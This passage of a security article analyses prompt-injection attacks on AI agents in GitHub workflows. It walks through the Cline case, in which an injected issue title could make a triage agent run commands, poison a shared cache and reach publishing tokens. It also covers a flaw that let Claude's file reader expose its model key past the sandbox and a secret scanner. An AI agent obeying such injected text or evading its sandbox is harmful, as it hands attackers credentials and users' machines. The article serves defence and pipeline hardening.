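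GitHub had started on such controls before GitLost, though the timing suggests a connection. GitHub's gateway documentation, *gh aw mcpg*, describes "allow-only" rules for what an agent can read and "write-sink" rules for where it can write. In March 2026, GitHub extended the write-sink rules to every non-GitHub tool server behind the gateway. *Under the hood* had also promised rules based on whether data was public or private. Rojas says the October release includes "enclaves", intended to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories. No one seems to have published a repeat of Noma's attack against the newer defaults.

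A simple public-or-private rule will sometimes block legitimate work. For example, a workflow that updates a public manual may need to read private design notes, and its author may turn off the protection to allow this. The workflow would then rely on the model again to decide what to disclose. The rule may also miss private data from outside GitHub. As described, GitHub's March change filters only GitHub inputs, so a company wiki connected through another tool server would probably need its own restrictions.

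The public project can avoid an exemption by using two workflows. One answers strangers using only public reports and has no token for other repositories. The other searches the private repositories and posts its findings in a private tracker. Everyone who can read that tracker must also have access to those repositories. A maintainer can then copy anything suitable into the public reply. Strangers will wait longer for an answer when the related bug is in private code, but an injected instruction in their report can't make the public workflow reveal that code.

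## How do separated stages become connected again?

Two workflows can have separate tokens and still affect each other through something else they share. This happened in the repository of Cline, an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installs. One workflow had a model read strangers' bug reports, and another built and published a new version of Cline every night. The first workflow had no publishing token, but in February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline with a token the second used.

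### The job without a publishing token

Cline's maintainers added the triage workflow on 21 December 2025 to give new issues a quick first response. It started Anthropic's Claude Code agent whenever anyone with a GitHub account opened an issue, and it put the issue's title directly into the prompt. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the job's GitHub token could write to issues and read the code but not change it. The job also had a key for calling the model. The release workflows held the tokens for publishing to npm, the JavaScript package registry, and to two stores for editor extensions.

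The triage job's credentials kept it fairly well isolated, but Claude could run commands, change files and fetch web pages, so an injection in an issue's title could make it run an attacker's program on the runner. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, tested this in a copy of the repository, and Claude Opus 4.5 followed the injected instruction in every attempt (adnanthekhan, 2026, *Clinejection*).

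The triage runner had no credentials that could publish Cline, but it could write to the repository's cache, where GitHub keeps files between runs so that jobs don't have to download the same packages again. The nightly release job loaded packages from that cache. An attacker who controlled the triage runner could leave altered files there, and the release job would run them with access to its publishing tokens. Khan points out that any workflow could use the cache, even one that never mentioned caching. Someone reviewing the triage workflow would therefore have seen no sign of its connection to the release job.

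Nightly and production releases weren't properly separate either. The production workflow didn't load the cache and required a maintainer's approval, but a nightly token could publish a production release directly, without going through that workflow. This was possible on the two extension stores, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, because they tie a token to a publisher, and the same publisher owned both the nightly and the production extension. It was possible on npm because the nightly and production builds of Cline's command-line program were versions of a single package.

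### From the warning to the unauthorised release

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately |
| 31 January to 3 February | Several nightly release runs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw; Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes but deletes the wrong npm token |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan they have working Cline credentials |
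| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February | Somebody uses the old npm token to publish version 2.3.0, which stays up for about eight hours |

Khan followed up three times in January and early February and received only an automatic ticket number. Cline later called its own response time "unacceptable".

On 9 February, Cline's staff checked their work on npm's management page, which showed no active tokens. The page didn't list the exposed one. Khan forwarded the anonymous email to Cline, which replied that every earlier token was now invalid, but the exposed npm token still worked.

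The unauthorised package's only functional change from the previous release was an installation script that installed the agent program OpenClaw. The package was downloaded about 4,000 times before Cline replaced it, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which quotes the blog of the company grith.ai. Fewer machines may have been affected than that title suggests, because automated builds also download packages.

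Cline compared all the releases from the period with its source code and found no other unauthorised version. The editor extensions, which presumably account for most of the five million installs, were unaffected. Cline maintains that OpenClaw poses no security risk. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) treats it as more of a risk, because OpenClaw can run commands and read files, and would be very useful to an attacker who found a way to send it instructions. An attacker could also have used the same token to publish something much more harmful.

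### How did somebody get the token?

Cline has confirmed that the unauthorised publisher used the token Cline had failed to revoke. The evidence about how the publisher obtained it is less direct.

| Claim | Status |
| --- | --- |
| An injection could make the triage agent run commands | Confirmed by Khan's test in a copy of the repository |
| The triage job shared a cache with the nightly release job | Confirmed by Cline |
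| Somebody altered files in Cline's cache | Inferred from the failed nightly runs |
| That person got in through the triage workflow | Inferred, because it was the easiest known way in |
| Somebody published version 2.3.0 with the old npm token | Confirmed by Cline |
| The same person did all of this | Unknown |

The failed runs are fairly strong evidence of tampering, because they showed a distinctive trace that a tool Khan had earlier released to demonstrate cache attacks leaves. The affected runs included the npm release job. The anonymous email also suggests that somebody had stolen credentials by 10 February. Its sender claimed that the npm and OpenVSX credentials both still worked. The npm credentials did, but by Cline's account the OpenVSX ones did not.

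The evidence for prompt injection is weaker. Khan calls the triage workflow the "most obvious path" but says it's unclear whether the intruder used it. Neither Khan nor Cline identifies an issue that contained a successful injection. Snyk and grith.ai still describe the injection as the established cause, while the AI Incident Database records everyone's role as alleged.

This uncertainty changes little for a developer with a similar pipeline, because Khan's test and Cline's own account show that the path was open. But it does limit what the incident proves about attackers. If the thief got into the cache some other way, this was an ordinary credential theft in a project that also had an injection flaw.

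### Which changes would have stopped it?

| What failed | Change that would have stopped it | What would remain possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The triage agent could run commands | No tools in triage | Entry through another workflow that runs outsiders' code |
| The nightly release job loaded shared files | No caches in release jobs | A malicious package that the job downloads afresh |
| Nightly tokens could publish production releases | Separate package names, publishers and tokens for nightly builds | Malicious nightly builds |
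| The exposed npm token still worked | Verified revocation | Use of the token before its revocation |

Giving the triage model no tools would have kept an injection from running anything. Khan recommended a milder version, in which Claude could still read files and use a few GitHub commands. A tool-less model could do most of the job by classifying the issue and leaving the reply to ordinary code. In November 2026, Worty and Madder reported in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* that an injection in a Codex repository workflow could reach the project's release pipeline. OpenAI replaced the agent in that workflow with a model call that has no command tools. However, Antipov (2026) notes in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* that the tests didn't fully prove the attack against OpenAI's own configuration.

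Removing caches from release jobs protects against more than prompt injection. A release job that loads no shared files is safe from cache tampering by any workflow in the repository, whereas taking away the triage agent's tools blocks only one route of attack. Without a cache, each release spends a few extra minutes downloading files, which hardly matters for a build that runs at night.

Separate names and tokens would not have prevented a theft, but the stolen tokens would have worked only for nightly builds. This separation requires a second package on npm, with a token limited to it, and a second publisher in the extension stores, where all tokens from one publisher have the same permissions regardless of their names.

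**Verified revocation** means trying the old credential to confirm that the service rejects it, which takes a minute or two. Of these changes, it is the only one that could have prevented the release of 17 February once somebody had the token. Cline now requires such a check instead of relying on a management page.

Responding quickly to Khan's first report would probably have helped as much as any of them. The suspicious failures began 30 days after that report, and Cline fixed the workflow on day 39.

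Cline removed its AI triage workflows, stopped using caches in every workflow that handles publishing credentials, and replaced its stored npm token with temporary ones. This last method, called trusted publishing, leaves no long-lived token to steal or forget. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a flaw in the method that exposed packages with ten million combined downloads. Trusted publishing also can't protect a release job that is already running an attacker's code, because that code can request a temporary token just as the real release script does.

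GitHub (2026), which owns npm, introduced staged publishing in May as a further barrier for that case. A project that opts in can let its automated workflow upload a release, but the release stays private until a person approves it with a second authentication factor, so a stolen workflow token is not enough to publish. Other changes would have limited the spread of version 2.3.0. GitHub announced that npm 12 would stop running installation scripts by default. Its update service, Dependabot, now waits three days before proposing a routine update, and the unauthorised package was gone after eight hours.

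### A partial repair to the shared cache

Since 26 June 2026, GitHub has also prevented any run that an outsider can trigger from changing the cache of a project's main branch, though the run can still read it (*Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers*, 2026). An outsider could trigger Cline's triage job by opening an issue, so this rule would probably have stopped the job from altering the files that the release job loaded.

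The rule depends on what starts a run, regardless of what the run reads. Scheduled runs keep full access to the cache because outsiders can't start them. The bug-report summariser runs on a nightly schedule, so GitHub would treat it as trusted even though it reads only strangers' text. If somebody gave its model a command-line tool, an injection could write to the shared cache in the same way as before June.

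GitHub's newer `cache-mode` setting, which Gooding (2026) reported on 16 September in *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*, can close this gap. GitHub describes it as a way to give each workflow or job only the cache access it needs. The summariser's developer should use it to keep the model stage from writing to the cache. The release job should still avoid caches, since somebody may forget the setting in the next workflow. GitHub's *Dependency caching* advises treating any restored file as untrusted input, which is hard when the job is about to run thousands of restored package files.

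### A file reader next to the model key

Cline's stages were on different machines, but a flaw that Microsoft published in June 2026 connected two tools of the same agent on a single machine.

When outsiders could start the workflow, Anthropic's Claude Code action ran the agent's shell commands in a sandbox and removed credentials from the environment variables available to those commands. But the file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the agent's main process, so it could open the file that lists that process's environment variables, including the model key.

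Microsoft tested this in its lab with the protection for shell commands switched on. An injection led Claude to read the key and reveal it, bypassing both Claude's tendency to refuse to disclose credentials and GitHub's scanner, which hides known secrets. Microsoft says other credentials on the runner might also have been accessible. An attacker would still need a way to see the output, such as a public comment or log, but many workflows provide one.

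Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in version 2.1.128 of Claude Code. The file reader can no longer open several sensitive system files. This blocks the method Microsoft found, but it covers only the files on a list, so anything a developer leaves elsewhere on the runner may still be readable. Keeping the key out of the agent's process, as OpenAI does with its proxy, is a better design because it leaves fewer secrets that the file reader could expose.

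Microsoft first had a frontier model examine the running action from the outside for an hour, but it didn't find the flaw. The researchers found it after they gave the model the action's code and directed its work. Anthropic's engineers had clearly thought about the danger, since they had built a sandbox for the most powerful tool. A developer who reads "shell commands run in a sandbox" could reasonably conclude that the whole agent runs in one.

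Microsoft recommends both the Rule of Two and a separate model key for each workflow. If ten workflows shared one key, they would also share a bill and usage limits, and replacing the key after a leak would interrupt all ten. With separate keys, an unusual request can also be traced to the workflow whose key leaked.

### A checklist of hidden connections

Most of these connections exist for good reasons, such as saving time or avoiding duplicate accounts. They are easy to overlook because a workflow's list of permissions doesn't show them.

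| Connection | What to look for | Safer arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caches | A privileged job loads files that a less trusted job can write | No caches in release jobs; read-only access for model stages |
| Artifacts (files that one job saves for another) | The later job runs the file, or trusts a path or number in it | Fixed format, checked by the later job, and nothing executable |
| Shared machines | Jobs or tools use the same disk, memory or process | A new machine for each job; no secrets in the agent's process |
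| Tokens that can obtain stronger tokens | A job can request a publishing token or change the code of a job that has one | Count this ability as a publishing right |
| Jobs triggered by other jobs | The second job has more rights than the one that starts it | Explicit calls, with each secret passed by name |
| Shared accounts | Test and production releases have the same owner | Separate accounts and packages |

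Developers usually pass artifacts between stages deliberately, so they are more likely to think about an artifact than about a cache. But they may check only the part they expect to use. If the summariser's model stage saves a whole folder when the publishing stage needs one text file, a compromised package can add a script to that folder. The publishing stage should take only that file and treat it as text.

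A job can look harmless even though it holds a token that can obtain a stronger one. Under trusted publishing, a release job stores no npm token but has permission to obtain a temporary one. Anyone who searches the repository for stored secrets will find nothing and may conclude that the job can't publish. A token that can change the project's code can also be used to publish if a change to the main branch automatically starts a release.

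**Jobs triggered by other jobs** can have more rights than the jobs that triggered them. On GitHub, one workflow can start when another finishes. OWASP warns that the later workflow may have write access and secrets even if the earlier one had neither, and may use the earlier one's files without checking them. It recommends calling a reusable workflow explicitly instead. Even then, a single keyword can pass on all of the caller's secrets, so the author should name only the ones the called workflow needs.

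Approvals can create a similar connection. Some projects let a maintainer start tests on a stranger's pull request by writing a comment. If the workflow downloads the latest version of the pull request, it may run code that the stranger added after the maintainer looked. OWASP recommends that the maintainer approve one exact version. It also advises against requiring approval only for first-time contributors, because somebody can submit a harmless typo correction first and then run any code they like without approval.

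Computers that a project runs itself can carry files over from one job to the next and often have access to an internal network. OWASP's general rule is never to use them for public repositories.

### Drawing the pipeline as a graph

A checklist finds individual connections, but the damage at Cline required several in a row. A graph can show whether they join up.

Write down everything an attacker might control, including texts, agents, machines, caches, jobs, credentials and publishing rights. Draw an arrow from *u* to *v* if somebody who controls *u* could use it to gain control of *v*. Let *S* be the set of things that strangers can already write, and *P* the set of publishing rights to protect. Then work outwards from *S*:

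*R*₀ = *S*

*R*ₖ₊₁ = *R*ₖ together with every *v* that has an arrow from something in *R*ₖ

When the set stops growing, call it *R*. The pipeline fails the test if *R* contains anything in *P*. For a small project, this takes half an hour on paper.

Before the repair, the main path at Cline looked like this:

new issue → triage agent → triage runner → shared cache → nightly release job → publishing tokens → production releases

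Starting from a new issue, the test reaches production releases in six steps. On the way, it reaches the model key and a token that can edit issues, both on the triage runner. No single job on this path had both model access and a publishing token, so a reviewer who looked at one job at a time could have approved them all.

Cline cut the path in several places on 9 February, but an attacker could already have copied a token, so the graph alone would have made the pipeline look safer than it was. After a repair, *S* therefore has to include every credential that was in the old *R* and still works. For Cline, this meant the model key and all three publishing tokens. The npm token, which was one arrow away from a production release, stayed in *S* for another eight days.

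| Connection | Before 9 February | 9 to 17 February | After 17 February |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New issue → triage agent → triage runner | Open | Removed | Removed |
| Triage runner → shared cache | Open | Removed | Removed |
| Shared cache → nightly release job | Open | Removed | Removed |
| Copied npm token → production npm package | Open if somebody had copied it | Open | Removed |
| Nightly release job → nightly publishing rights | Open | Open | Open, with temporary tokens for npm |
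| Nightly publishing rights → production releases | Open | Open | Not among Cline's announced repairs |
| **Path from strangers to production releases** | **Yes** | **Yes, through the old token** | **None known** |

The two connections still open near the bottom don't fail the test, because nothing in *S* leads to the nightly release job any more. But through them, an attacker who got into that job another way, such as with a malicious package, could again reach every user. Separate publishers and package names would remove the last arrow.

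### What should count as an arrow?

An arrow should be drawn in the test only where an attacker's control passes from one stage to the next. If any influence counted, every useful pipeline would fail, because text from strangers' bug reports influences the summariser's output, and the publishing stage posts that output. If the publishing stage treats the summary as plain text and always posts it to the same page, an attacker can influence the post but can't use the token for anything else. That connection needs a note about the worst text that could get through, not an arrow to the token. If the script inserts the summary into a shell command, control does pass along, and the connection needs the arrow.

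A person's review belongs in the same category as long as the reviewer can realistically spot the problem. Microsoft observed someone testing injections on a copy of a documentation project. The project's agent could only search files, read them and propose changes, but the injection made it propose a page with hidden malicious code. A maintainer still had to accept the change. If a project merged its agent's proposals automatically, the code could have reached every visitor to its website.

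*S* should also include third-party packages, not only issues and comments. The summariser's model has no tools, so a malicious bug report can't make it write to a cache, but a compromised package in the same stage could write to one. Including packages in *S* makes the graph show why that stage needs restricted cache access.

Each resource that workflows share, such as a cache, should be a separate point in the graph. In a repository with 20 workflows, there are 380 ordered pairs in which one workflow might affect another, and nobody will check them all. A single point for the cache needs at most 40 arrows, one for each workflow that can write to it and one for each that can read from it. GitHub's change in June removed many of the write arrows.

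GitHub's code scanner, CodeQL, can do part of this work. One of its rules searches for outside text that could become commands in a run with access to the main branch's cache, and GitHub rates the rule's precision as high. The scanner's documentation also recommends strict isolation between untrusted and privileged runs. But Wang and colleagues found that ordinary methods of tracking untrusted data can't follow it through a model call, so developers should check by hand any workflow in which a model reads strangers' text.

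The test's bigger weakness is that people leave out arrows they don't know about. Cline's maintainers apparently didn't realise that the triage job could write to the release job's cache, and Anthropic's engineers had overlooked what the file reader could open. It is safer to start by assuming that any two jobs in the same repository or on the same machine are connected, and to remove an arrow only after naming the mechanism that blocks it. At Cline, saying that the triage job didn't use caching would not have been enough to remove the arrow, but a read-only cache token issued to that job by GitHub would have been.

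The graph also goes out of date. The December change that opened the path at Cline added a triage workflow and didn't need to change the release workflow, so a project that repeats the test only when it changes its release process would have missed the new path.
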